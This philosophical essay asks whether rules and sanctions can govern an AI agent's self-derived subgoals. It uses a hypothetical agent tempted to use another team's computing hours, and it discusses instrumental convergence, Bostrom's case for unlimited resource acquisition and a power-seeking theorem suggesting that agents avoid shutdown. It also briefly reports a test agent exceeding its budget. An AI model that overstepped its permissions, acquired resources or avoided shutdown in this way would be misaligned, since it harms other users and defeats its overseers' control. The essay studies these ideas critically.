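# Whether an AI agent's self-derived subgoals can be governed by norms and sanctions

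## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out the steps of a task, usually on a computer and with little human supervision. People seldom list everything a task requires, so the agent has to work some of it out. It may conclude that it needs something nobody told it to get, such as a password or more computing power. Getting it is then a subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves the task. Developers, users and lawmakers also give agents rules, and a subgoal can conflict with them.

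When an AI agent's subgoal conflicts with a rule, we can use the same word for both and say that the agent "must" get the computing power and "must" follow the rule. Philosophers have long asked whether these two uses of "must" have anything in common when applied to people. For AI agents, the question also matters in practice, because anyone who hopes to govern them with rules and penalties needs to know what the penalties would act on.

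### An agent that is 60 hours short

A research group gives an AI agent a set of simulations to finish by Friday. The agent has 100 hours of computing time on a cluster that several teams share, but the simulations, as the group wrote them, need 160. The group has also told the agent not to use other teams' allocations, but the cluster doesn't enforce this instruction. If the agent charged a job to another team's account, the cluster would run it. The agent works out that it is 60 hours short and forms the subgoal of getting 60 more.

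The agent could seek those hours by applying to the cluster's administrators for a larger allocation, asking the group to pay a commercial provider, or charging jobs to a team with unused hours. Only the last breaks the rule. It could also do without the hours by running the simulations at a lower resolution, if the group would accept that, or by reporting early in the week that it cannot meet the deadline. So the agent "needs" 60 hours only if the simulations, the deadline and the allocation all stay as they are.

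Rules of this kind exist. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a policy for the university's shared high-performance computers, bars AI agents from submitting or modifying jobs unless a user has explicitly approved the action. In experiments with *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, one agent used resources outside its set budget, and the researchers stopped the run.

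### Agents and how developers build them

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, lists four properties that a system must have to count as an agent, rather than offering a new definition. The system must work fairly independently of its user, pursue high-level objectives through long-term planning (which includes breaking goals into subgoals), be able to change things in its environment rather than only talk, and cope with incomplete instructions across a range of tasks. The simulation agent has all four. By these criteria, the ability to derive subgoals is part of what makes a system an agent, so a subgoal that nobody specified is not a sign of malfunction. The bar is fairly low in practice, however. To meet the planning requirement, a system need only reliably make at least three tool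 calls on its own from a high-level task description.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such systems. They first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then train it further by rewarding the outputs they want and "penalising" the ones they do not. Finally, they add software that connects the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a command line, so that it can plan, act, read the result and plan again.

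The user states a goal in ordinary language and the model produces the plan, so nobody has to program a rule such as "if short of hours, get more". The word "penalise" already has a technical use, for negative feedback that changes the model's internal settings during training. This use is not enough to show that developers already punish their models, but the shared word may not be an accident either.

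Verbs such as "pursue", "choose" and "conclude" also need care. Staufer and colleagues use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing humanlike intentions or consciousness to the systems. That convention is adequate for describing the example, but it leaves open whether a norm applies to the agent, since some philosophers hold that only a being with real intentions can follow or break one.

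### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake or that somebody has set for it. In this example, the final goal is to finish the simulations by Friday. Because the definition includes goals set by somebody else, it leaves open whether the agent cares about simulations, or about anything.

A subgoal, also called an instrumental goal, is something an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. One way to recognise a subgoal is to take the further goal away. If the group cancels the simulations on Wednesday, the agent has no more use for the 60 hours, and an agent that went on collecting hours all the same would have acquired either a new final goal or a habit. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment theory, makes the point with air travel. Everybody on an aeroplane has a ticket, yet it would be a mistake to infer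 that passengers have a drive to buy tickets. They wanted to go somewhere. (The entry's title names the thesis that a wide range of final goals share some subgoals, more computing power among them.)

A self-derived subgoal is one that nobody specified and that the agent reached through its own planning or learned behaviour. If the group had written "if you run short, apply for more hours", the subgoal would have come from the group. A subgoal that followed from "do whatever it takes" would be harder to classify, and real instructions are often similarly ambiguous.

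The definition covers both planning and learned behaviour because an agent can arrive at the same subgoal either way. In Arbital's description of planning, a system seeks computing power because it represents itself as a program that achieves more with more resources. A system can also learn to seek computing power without this insight. During training, extra computing power happened to be followed by success, the training process reinforced whatever had led to that success, and the system now repeats the pattern. Somebody who sees only the agent's request for 60 hours cannot tell which produced it. The difference may still matter for penalties, since an agent that plans can take an announced penalty into account in a way that one acting on a trained reflex perhaps cannot.

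### Rules, norms and sanctions

An imposed rule is a requirement or prohibition that the agent receives from a developer, operator, user or law, such as the ban on other teams' allocations. The final goal, "finish the simulations by Friday", is also an instruction, and both it and the ban come from the research group. The agent added the step from 160 and 100 to 60, so the example is not a contest between the agent's own goals and rules from outside.

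"Norm" is a wider word than "rule". A norm is a standard by which conduct can be correct or incorrect, and its opposite is a regularity, which is only a pattern in what happens. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), explains the contrast by comparing laws of nature with laws of the state. When events do not match a supposed law of nature, scientists correct the law. When people do not match a law of the state, the authorities try in the first place to correct the people. (Sometimes they change the law instead, as von Wright admits, so what counts is where the fault is presumed to lie.)

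Suppose that the simulation agent has stayed within its own allocation in 95 of its last 100 tasks. This is a regularity, and if the agent goes over in each of the next ten tasks, only the figures need revising. The prohibition on charging another team's account does not change with the figures. Each such charge is wrong under that rule, and would be even if the agent made one every day.

A regularity can look like a norm from outside. In another of Arbital's examples, a chess program usually protects its pawns, and a spectator might write down "protect your pawns" as one of its rules. If the program then sacrifices a pawn because that gives it the best chance of checkmate, it breaks the spectator's rule without making a mistake. The same could be true of an agent that usually seeks more computing time. The pattern alone does not show that the agent ought to seek it, or that it would be at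 fault if it stopped.

Von Wright's account of customs suggests that social pressure might turn a pattern into a norm, which frequency does not do. A habit is a regularity in one individual's behaviour, whereas a custom puts pressure on the members of a community, who disapprove of departures from it. If the teams on the cluster happen to release their unused hours every Thursday, they have a habit, which becomes something a team can violate once they start to reproach any team that keeps its hours.

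A sanction is a disadvantage attached to the violation of a norm because it is a violation. In *Norms and Existence*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright defines a sanction slightly differently, as an explicit or implicit threat of punishment for disobedience. The threat works through fear, which gives subjects a motive to obey when they are tempted to disobey and have no other reason to obey. It works only if they believe that the punishment will follow. The first definition is broader and does not mention fear, so it leaves open whether a sanction could work on a system that fears nothing.

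The words "because it is a violation" distinguish a sanction from a price or a containment measure. If the group warns the agent that it will lose all its remaining hours for running one job on another team's account, that loss is a sanction. A commercial provider's hourly fee is a price, because an agent that pays it has done nothing wrong. Termination is a less clear case. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* lets staff immediately terminate autonomous workflows and their jobs. This could be a punishment, but the policy's stated concern is that agents may behave unpredictably and get round safeguards. That makes termination look more like containment, which staff would want whether or not anyone deserved punishment.

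Punishment also presupposes disobedience, which von Wright distinguishes from failing to carry out an order. In his sense, a subject disobeys an order only if it understands the order, is able to do what it requires, and does not even try. An agent that charges another team because somebody mislabelled an account has broken the rule as written without disobeying it. He concedes that there is no sharp border between disobedience and failure in individual cases, and the border is presumably even harder to find with an AI agent.

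### Four questions in one

With these terms in hand, the question whether norms and sanctions can govern a self-derived subgoal comes apart into four.

Does the subgoal bind the agent? Suppose the agent still aims to finish by Friday and has worked out that it needs 60 more hours to do so. It could get them by filling in a form, but it doesn't. Many people would say that something has gone wrong. On one view, the agent has violated a requirement, because anyone who holds to an end must take the means to it. A sceptic can reply that there are only two facts here, what the simulations consume and what the agent is doing, and that neither contains an "ought".

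Even if the subgoal does bind, it may not bind in the way the rule does. The group can lift the prohibition just by saying so, but it can't end the shortage that way, though a programmer could by finding a faster algorithm. Von Wright calls both commands and directions for reaching an end "norms", but treats them as different kinds. In *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of the book, he accepts that an agent can command itself only in a secondary sense of "command". Someone might object that the 60 hours are more than a self-command, since they follow from an order the group gave, and an order to reach an end passes some of its authority down to the means. It is then unclear how much authority the order could pass down when the same group has forbidden one of the means.

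Both questions assume that a norm can bind the agent. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it obeys the person who set the dial. The assumption is easy to miss in the University of Arizona policy, which says that agents may not submit jobs without approval and then that users must maintain oversight of their agents. The second rule plainly binds people. The first might bind the agents, or it might be a short way of telling people what not to let their agents do. If only people can be bound, then the prohibition in the simulation example was a rule for the research group, and the sentence in the agent's instructions was an input that made some of its actions less likely.

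A penalty may change what an agent does without changing its subgoal. A heavy penalty for charging other teams' accounts would still leave the agent 60 hours short, and it might then fill in the form or look for a way to use the idle hours unnoticed. Either way, it is still pursuing the same subgoal. A penalty during training could perhaps make the agent less inclined to form such subgoals at all. But whoever imposes a penalty has to attach it to something observable, and a job on the wrong account is easier to observe than an aim. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so an overseer may find the subgoal stated there, if those steps are a faithful guide to what drives the agent. Penalties can work this way whether or not the agent is bound by a norm, just as an electric fence keeps cattle in a field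 without their being subject to any rule.

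## How an agent reasons from a goal to a subgoal

The simulation agent's move from "finish by Friday" to "get 60 more hours" follows a pattern philosophers call the practical syllogism. The reasoning starts from a goal and a belief about how to achieve it, and ends in an action, an intention or a new subgoal. It resembles a logical proof, but whether it is one depends largely on whether the agent has any other means to its goal. Having other means also changes how a rule can affect the subgoal.

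### Aristotle's coat and Anscombe's cow

Aristotle's treatise on how animals move, *De Motu Animalium* (Chapter 7), gives the example of a man who needs a covering. A coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. The reasoning can run through several stages. If he needs B to make a coat, and A to get B, he starts by getting A.

The simulation agent can reason in the same way. To finish by Friday, it needs 60 more hours. To get them from the administrators, it has to submit a form that requires a project code, so it begins by looking up the code. Each of these is a subgoal of the one before it, and looking up the code is the only one the agent can do straight away.

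Aristotle's example has a gap, however, because a man who needs a covering could use a blanket instead of a coat. He needs a coat only if nothing else will do, or if he has already chosen one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues that the passage explains how the sight of a desired object sets any animal in motion, including insects, rather than how somebody thinks a problem through. An animal wants to drink, sees something drinkable and immediately drinks. Aristotle compares this to the way a thinker who holds two premises together draws the conclusion. On this reading, only the covering example involves working out a means. Other scholars, including Martha Nussbaum, interpret the passage differently.

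The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* revived interest in the subject, thought it absurd to suppose that people go through all the steps of a practical syllogism in their heads. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) explains her view that the syllogism describes an order that is present whenever somebody acts intentionally. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a cistern with poisoned water, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. He may not think through any of this, yet he can say why he is doing each thing. His answers run from means to end. Thompson's encyclopedia article on the book, also titled *Intention* (1998), points out that this is the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons.

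Someone reading the simulation agent's log could ask the same "why?" about each entry and recover the same order. That would not show that the agent had deliberated. It also would not show that the agent knows what it is doing in Anscombe's sense, because her poisoner knows his reasons without having to observe himself.

Anscombe also denied that the goal is one of the premises. Suppose a farmer goes to Hereford market because it has good Jersey cows. Adding the premise "I want a Jersey cow" would only add another fact, and people can use the same fact for different ends. In a later essay, Anscombe describes a woman who sees a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. Her wish is one of the facts she reasons from, and her aim is to be rid of it. Similarly, a saboteur could use the fact that "the group wants the simulations by Friday" to decide which jobs to disrupt. When that sentence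 appears in the agent's instructions, having the simulations by Friday becomes the agent's goal only if the agent works towards it.

### A means the agent cannot do without

Von Wright gave the pattern its standard modern form in a paper of 1963. A wants E; unless A does M, E will not come about; so A must do M. His example was a hut that nobody can make habitable without heating it. The simulation agent fits the schema:

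- The agent aims to finish the simulations by Friday.
- Unless it gets 60 more hours, it will not finish them by Friday.
- So it must get 60 more hours.

With everything else held fixed, the middle line is true. The conclusion is still puzzling, because it is about what an agent must do, while the middle line is a fact about computing. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018) note in *Practical Inference* that von Wright declared the inference valid in its own right, which they think could be called ad hoc. They repair the inference by replacing its first line, "A wants to make the hut habitable", with the claim that A has obliged herself to make it habitable. If every sequence of actions that makes the hut habitable includes heating it, then an obligation to carry out such a sequence includes an obligation to heat the hut.

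This argument is valid, but Zwart and colleagues concede that wanting something is different from obliging oneself to do it. Wants arise unbidden and fluctuate, whereas people take on an obligation by making a decision at a definite moment. The proof yields a "must" because its first line already contains one. Whether a goal alone can produce a binding "must" is a separate dispute. Substituting an obligation for a want is easier to justify for the simulation agent than for the owner of the hut, because the research group ordered the agent to finish and the formalism also covers obligations that other people impose. But the substitution assumes that an AI agent can be under an obligation.

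### One means among several

Needing 60 hours does not settle where to get them. Suppose the agent now reasons as follows:

- The agent aims to get 60 more hours.
- If it charges its jobs to a team with unused hours, it will get them.
- So it must charge its jobs to that team.

This doesn't follow, because the agent believes only that the means is sufficient for the end. In von Wright's schema, the agent believes the means is necessary: if the simulations finish by Friday, it must have got 60 more hours. Without that belief, inferring the means from the end is like inferring from a wet street that it has rained, when somebody may have washed it. The agent may be able to buy hours from a commercial provider instead.

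Most accounts of practical reasoning avoid the problem by using only examples of necessary means. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) complain in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* that this is an oversimplification. Small argues that means are normally sufficient but not necessary. A hungry person who eats a sandwich, for example, could just as well have eaten something else. If reasoning were good only when it led to a necessary means, a great deal of sensible behaviour would count as irrational.

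In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a separate logic for such cases. Ordinary logic never leads from truths to a falsehood. Kenny wanted rules that never lead from a plan that satisfies the agent's wants to one that does not. He called the property these rules preserve "satisfactoriness", and he obtained the rules by reversing ordinary logic. If A! means "let it be the case that A", then whenever ordinary logic allows a step from A to B, Kenny's allows one from B! to A!. For example, let H mean "the agent has 60 more hours" and C mean "the agent charges the other team". C, together with the belief that C brings H, entails H, so the agent may pass from H! to C!. It may equally pass from H! to buying hours, if buying would supply them.

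The result permits the agent to choose C but does not require it. Even so, Kenny's logic supports some routes in the simulation example more strongly than others. An application to the administrators secures the hours only if they approve it, and the commercial provider supplies them only if the group pays. The cluster would run a job charged to the other team without anyone's consent. If the agent considers only what would be enough to get the hours, this forbidden route has the strongest support.

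Small reports that Anscombe rejected Kenny's logic for three reasons. It cannot handle necessary means, since an agent may need 60 more hours to finish but having them does not guarantee that it finishes. It therefore leaves out the step that von Wright's schema captures. It also lets a reasoner add anything to a plan. "The agent gets 60 hours and deletes another team's files" entails "the agent gets 60 hours", so Kenny's rule allows the agent to pass from the modest plan to the destructive one. Kenny could reply that deleting files would frustrate other wants, but those wants rule out the deletion only if they are part of the goal from which the agent reasons, and people who give instructions leave most such wants unstated.

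Anscombe's deeper objection was that a second logic is unnecessary. A gardener who wants spectacular growth may put certain substances in the soil because they feed the plants. A botanist who finds the same substances there predicts spectacular growth. Both rely on the same two conditional statements, but the gardener reasons from the growth to the substances and the botanist from the substances to the growth. Likewise, the agent could use "if the agent charges the other team, it will get 60 more hours" to make a plan, and an administrator could use it to make a forecast. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, also holds that practical reasoning needs no special logical principles. Small agrees with Anscombe that reasoning is practical because of how it is used, but argues that this use gives it a distinctive form.

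Another approach is to treat a sufficient means as necessary by defining the goal more narrowly. If the agent's real aim was to get 60 hours as quickly as possible, and charging the other team is the quickest way, then it must charge the other team. Small thinks this usually misdescribes people's goals. Someone who takes the more pleasant of two routes to work need not have set out to travel as pleasantly as possible, and would have given up no goal by taking the quicker one. The objection may be weaker for an AI agent that developers have trained to prefer fast solutions, because it would have had the narrower goal before it chose.

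### An action, an intention or an "ought"

The last line in each example so far could have been a statement about what the agent must do, a decision to do it, or the action itself, and philosophers have defended each of these as the conclusion of such reasoning.

In *Intention*, Anscombe attacked the view that practical reasoning is ordinary reasoning about a practical subject and ends in a belief such as "I ought to get 60 more hours". Small cites Joseph Raz as a recent defender of this view. The view makes it easy to say what the reasoning proves, but it leaves a gap between the conclusion and the conduct, because an agent can believe that it ought to submit a form and still not submit it.

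Aristotle closes the gap by making the action the conclusion. Someone who holds both premises acts at once, unless something forces or stops them. Anscombe agreed that the conclusion is an action, and held that the premises show what the action is for. Frey (2023) goes further and holds that a practical syllogism represents an order of means and ends, and that this order makes an event an action of a particular kind. Interruption is a difficulty for the view that the conclusion is an action. If the cluster goes down just before the agent submits its form, the agent has on this view reached no conclusion, although it had already worked out what to do.

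An intention avoids that difficulty. Von Wright had ended his 1963 schema with "must", but in *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972) he began from an agent's intention and a belief about what the agent has to do to carry it out. Zwart and colleagues quote his final version, in which the agent concludes by intending to take the necessary means. They observe that every account they know of that makes the inference valid starts and ends with the same kind of thing. Von Wright's goes from intention to intention, their own from obligation to obligation, and the philosopher John Broome's from "Chris will buy a boat" to "Chris will borrow money".

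The intention view seems the most useful for subgoals, because a subgoal can outlast any one action. If the administrators refuse the agent's first application on Tuesday and the agent then revises the form or asks the group for money, it is still pursuing the subgoal it formed on Monday, even though the act of submitting the first form is over. Aristotle's example also leaves room for an intention, since "I need a coat" comes before any sewing. But the intention view explains a subgoal well only if something in the agent functions as an intention. An agent's written plan is some evidence of that, though it may misdescribe what drives the agent.

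### How a further premise cancels the conclusion

In a deductive proof, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Practical reasoning usually lacks this property, so philosophers call it defeasible. Anscombe imagined a man over 60 who reasons that vitamin X is good for men his age, that pigs' tripe is full of it, and that here is some pigs' tripe. He therefore takes some. Small points out that even if all of this is true, the man may have good reason not to eat the tripe. He may be a vegetarian or already full, or the tripe may be meant for somebody else.

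The simulation agent is in a similar position, since the unused hours belong to another team. The prohibition gives the agent a reason against drawing the conclusion, but its belief about means remains true, because charging the other team would still supply 60 hours. A cost works in much the same way. The provider can supply the hours, but at a high enough price the group would rather have the results a week late. The agent might also learn that the other team has used up its hours since Monday, which defeats the reasoning in a different way because the means no longer works.

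*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) presents a formal logic that distinguishes these cases. It represents an agent's preferences as a ranked list of acceptable outcomes. In one example, Alice's first choice for Saturday is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. If she believes that John is away, she intends to see her parents instead. If John is at home but confined there for a minor crime, and the law forbids visits to him, she again goes to her parents, because the logic removes forbidden outcomes from what the researchers call her social intentions.

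Suppose the simulation agent's options, in order, are charging the other team, applying for more hours, and lowering the resolution. Any agent that reasons in this way will drop the first option from its intentions if it believes the other team has no hours left. The prohibition removes that option only from the agent's social intentions, and only an agent that never knowingly commits itself to anything forbidden limits itself to those. The designer has to build in or train the disposition to treat a rule as a reason for moving down the list, because the agent's goal doesn't provide it.

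A rule's effect on the reasoning also depends on whether it forbids a necessary means. The group's ban on using other teams' allocations removes one of several ways to get more computing time, so the agent can obey it, keep its subgoal of 60 more hours and look elsewhere. If the group had banned all extra computing time, von Wright's middle line would lead to a different conclusion, that the agent will not get the 60 hours and so will not finish by Friday. The agent would then have to break the rule, abandon the deadline or ask the group to change something.

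Zwart and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely say that a goal strictly requires a certain step, only that it normally does. Somebody may find another way to reach the goal, as a programmer would by writing a faster version of the simulations. Beliefs that a means is sufficient are just as open to revision. Van Berkel and colleagues say that many of these beliefs come from experience. A person who has opened parcels with a knife expects a knife to work again, until one damages the contents. An agent that got extra hours by filling in a form last month has the same kind of evidence that a form will work today.

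### Needs that come with the task

Another of Aristotle's ideas leads to subgoals without requiring anyone to reason. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies it to AI, starting from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that purpose. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts. However complicated their inner workings, their ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, and different people may impose different ends at each stage.

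Hypothetical necessity is Aristotle's term for what must be so if a given end is to be achieved. A house needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, and a bed has to be stable and roughly horizontal, although nothing in the wood itself is directed at sleep. Fourie argues that acquiring resources can become necessary for an AI system in this way, and he does not count this as a malfunction. If training rewards long-range planning and the deployed system runs short of resources, the end that people imposed may require it to get more, even though no designer wrote "acquire resources".

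Resource-seeking can also arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Suppose the cluster's software suggests whichever account has the most spare hours, and the agent has learned in training to accept default settings. The agent could then use another team's hours on a task that didn't need them. The software designers and the agent's trainers each had a purpose, but neither group intended the combined effect.

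Fourie concludes that we should manage such goals and not expect to eliminate them as we would software bugs, because nobody can foresee every accident and hypothetical necessity follows from the task itself. He suggests shaping the ends, the environment and the available actions so that whatever the system needs to do stays acceptable, and perhaps reducing how far ahead it plans.

Fourie's argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that the empirical evidence on instrumental goals is limited. It also gives less support than it seems to for managing such goals rather than eliminating them. The research group could eliminate the agent's need for more hours by allocating 160, and Fourie's shorter planning periods would make resources less necessary. A particular subgoal can therefore disappear, even if people who want long tasks done with scarce resources will keep creating new ones. Hypothetical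 necessity also covers only what the end requires. The agent needs 60 more hours for the task as it stands, but it does not need to get them from the other team's account, so Fourie's argument gives no reason to think that the forbidden route is unavoidable.

Fourie adds that hypothetical necessity is "not (yet) a claim about deliberation or practical reason". A house needs bricks, for example, although it cannot reason about how to get them. Similarly, the simulations needed 60 more hours on Monday morning before the agent had done any arithmetic, and would have needed them even if the agent had never noticed the shortage. The need became a subgoal when the agent began to act on it. To explain that step, we need either reasoning of the kind that Anscombe and von Wright describe or a learned habit that produces the same behaviour.

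If Fourie is right, the "self" in "self-derived subgoal" cannot mean that the subgoal originated with the agent, because the agent only discovered a requirement that already existed. The group chose the simulations and the deadline, and the shortage followed from those choices and the size of the allocation. In the accidental cases, "derived" fits badly because the agent worked nothing out. The phrase is still accurate in the limited sense that nobody specified the subgoal.

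Someone might object that Fourie's comparison with the bed understates what training can do. He himself describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. We can call such a goal imposed, because training caused it, but nobody chose it the way a carpenter chooses what a bed is for. A subgoal serving such a goal would come less from anyone's instructions than the 60 hours do.

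The choice among sufficient means is also more the agent's own than the need is. The agent could meet the deadline and cover the shortage by filling in a form, asking for money or charging another team, so the deadline and the shortage alone cannot explain why it chooses one of these. Its training may have inclined it towards one option, and its instructions tell it to avoid one. The group set a task that required 60 more hours, but that doesn't mean it decided that another team should supply them.

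## Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

If the research group swapped its simulations for another job, such as searching for large prime numbers, the agent could easily run short of computing time again and form the same subgoal for a different reason. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like this to the claim that a wide range of final goals share some subgoals. If it is right, someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can still guess part of what it will try to get.

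The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of the thesis in 2008. He held that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On this definition, designers can remove a drive, but only if they notice it and act against it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) builds on Omohundro's idea but avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He lists five subgoals that would help agents achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

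The list of shared subgoals matters to Bostrom because he also defends the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be brilliant at all of these and have no final goal except calculating digits of pi. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a system's final goal from its intelligence, but we can still predict some of its behaviour, because agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same subgoals. Bostrom expects these predictions to be more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

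### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's convergence thesis is that some things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, and that this implies they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argue that a thing can be useful to many agents without many of them pursuing it.

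Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The simulation agent could have either kind of reason to leave the 60 hours alone. The application form might take until Thursday to complete, or the only hours on offer might belong to another team. The second reason applies only if the agent gives some weight to the other team's claim.

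Someone might reply that a superintelligent agent would face lower costs because it could make a fortune with little effort. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. But this seems to overlook the agent's skill, which also affects what an action costs. Whatever it wants, an agent that can get 60 hours in a second gives up less of what it could otherwise have done than one that needs a day.

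### How much an agent would try to get

People gather far more than they need to survive, and Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives such as status. He gives two reasons why a superintelligent system without such motives might still seek more than the hardware it needs to run. First, with advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, because the system can turn them into computers, backup copies or defences. Second, they would become easy to acquire. Once the system can build a space probe that copies itself, one successful launch is enough to begin settling much of the observable universe. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant resources to compute better plans for the planet and to protect it.

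He extends the argument to goals that look easy to complete. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. After making the paperclips, it cannot be certain that it counted them correctly or that they all meet the specification, so it uses extra resources to check, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with.

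A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the last condition. Say the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves the remaining chance. The first check lowers that chance by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter, and the tenth by about a thousandth. The agent never has a reason to stop if checking has no downside, but it stops after three checks if each one has a downside equivalent to a tenth of a percentage point.

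Bostrom acknowledges that his case for unlimited acquisition depends on there being no relevant drawback. Agents that can't acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything. An agent that doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals also faces strategic considerations that he thinks nobody yet fully understands. His case is weakest for agents like the simulation agent, which has rivals for the cluster and cannot expand freely.

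In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular action. Promoting a goal seems to mean making it more likely to be achieved, which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't be that baseline, because sometimes doing nothing is what promotes the goal. For example, a job applicant who will get the post as long as he doesn't pester the committee promotes his goal by doing nothing, yet doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines.

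The claim about resources also needs a comparison. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but that should worry us only if agents often have to choose between the two. Sharadin says that, in the same way, almost anyone has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. It would be more worrying if extreme amounts promoted almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but for many goals they don't. Somebody who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

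The paperclip example suggests a reply, which is that a million dollars might make the buyer very slightly more likely to get the gum, since they could pay somebody to check that the shop is open. But the trouble of acquiring a million dollars easily outweighs such a small benefit, and Sharadin says in a footnote that such reasons are probably very weak. For modest goals, then, he and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, and what an agent does will depend on how much trouble the extra resources are to get.

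Goals with no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi, pose a harder problem for Sharadin. He grants for the sake of argument that possessing extreme amounts of resources would help with them more than possessing moderate amounts. But an agent has to pursue resources before it can possess them, and pursuing extreme amounts is more difficult and can go wrong in more damaging ways. This is a good reason to doubt that pursuing more is always better, though a weaker one for an agent that could expand at little risk.

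He also tests an account on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. Counting a grain of sand brings an agent closer to having counted them all, but stockpiling energy doesn't. This account would weaken the convergence thesis, since most means would not count as promoting a goal. Buying a counting machine, for example, would not promote the goal of counting sand until the machine had counted something. Defenders of this account usually combine it with probability, which brings back the need for a comparison.

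None of this counts against the simulation agent's subgoal. Getting 60 more hours makes it much more likely to finish by Friday, though getting 6,000 instead of 60 would add almost nothing. The convergence thesis is therefore best supported for moderate amounts of a resource, and an agent can break the group's rule by taking a moderate amount from the wrong account.

### The power-seeking theorem

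In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that supports a form of convergence without any assumptions about space travel. In a toy example, an agent has two possible moves. Going left takes it to end state A, where it stays. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can move to end state B, C or D and stay there. Each end state carries a reward. Because we know nothing about the agent's goal, we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution.

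Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. A reward-maximising agent goes left if the highest-reward state is A, which is one case in four, and goes to the hub in the other three. The agent doesn't value the hub itself and goes there only because it leads to more end states.

We can also reach this result by counting. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and 18 of these put the highest reward beyond the hub. This is closer to the method of the theorem, which, as Thorstad explains, defines "most" reward functions in terms of most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. If A stands for being shut down, the example suggests that most reward functions would favour avoiding it, because an agent that has been shut down can't go anywhere else.

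The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent gets a reward in each state it visits, gives less weight to later rewards, and follows whichever policy yields the highest total.

The result depends on each of these assumptions. In the toy example, the hub delays the agent by one step. Suppose that rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that the hub itself gives no reward, and that the agent values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its present value. Going right to the hub is optimal if γ times the best of B, C and D is greater than A. The best of the three is 3/4 on average, so the hub is optimal with probability 3γ/4. For a patient agent with γ at 0.9, this is 67.5 per cent of cases. With γ at 0.5, it falls to 37.5 per cent, so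 A is the better choice in most cases.

The three states beyond the hub also have to differ in ways that matter to the agent. If B, C and D always carried the same reward, a patient agent would be about as likely to go left as right. Someone who applies the theorem to a real system therefore has to judge which outcomes count as different, because the mathematics does not determine this.

### When designers choose the rewards

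Thorstad objects to what people infer from such theorems. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem shows only that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and an agent can keep its options open without taking over anything.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem ignores designers, who can give A the highest reward if they want the agent to go there. The figure of 18 in 24 describes what would happen if somebody shuffled the rewards, and doesn't measure how often a designer who is trying to choose well will fail. He says that choosing the right rewards may be difficult, but that people who rely on the difficulty have to argue for it.

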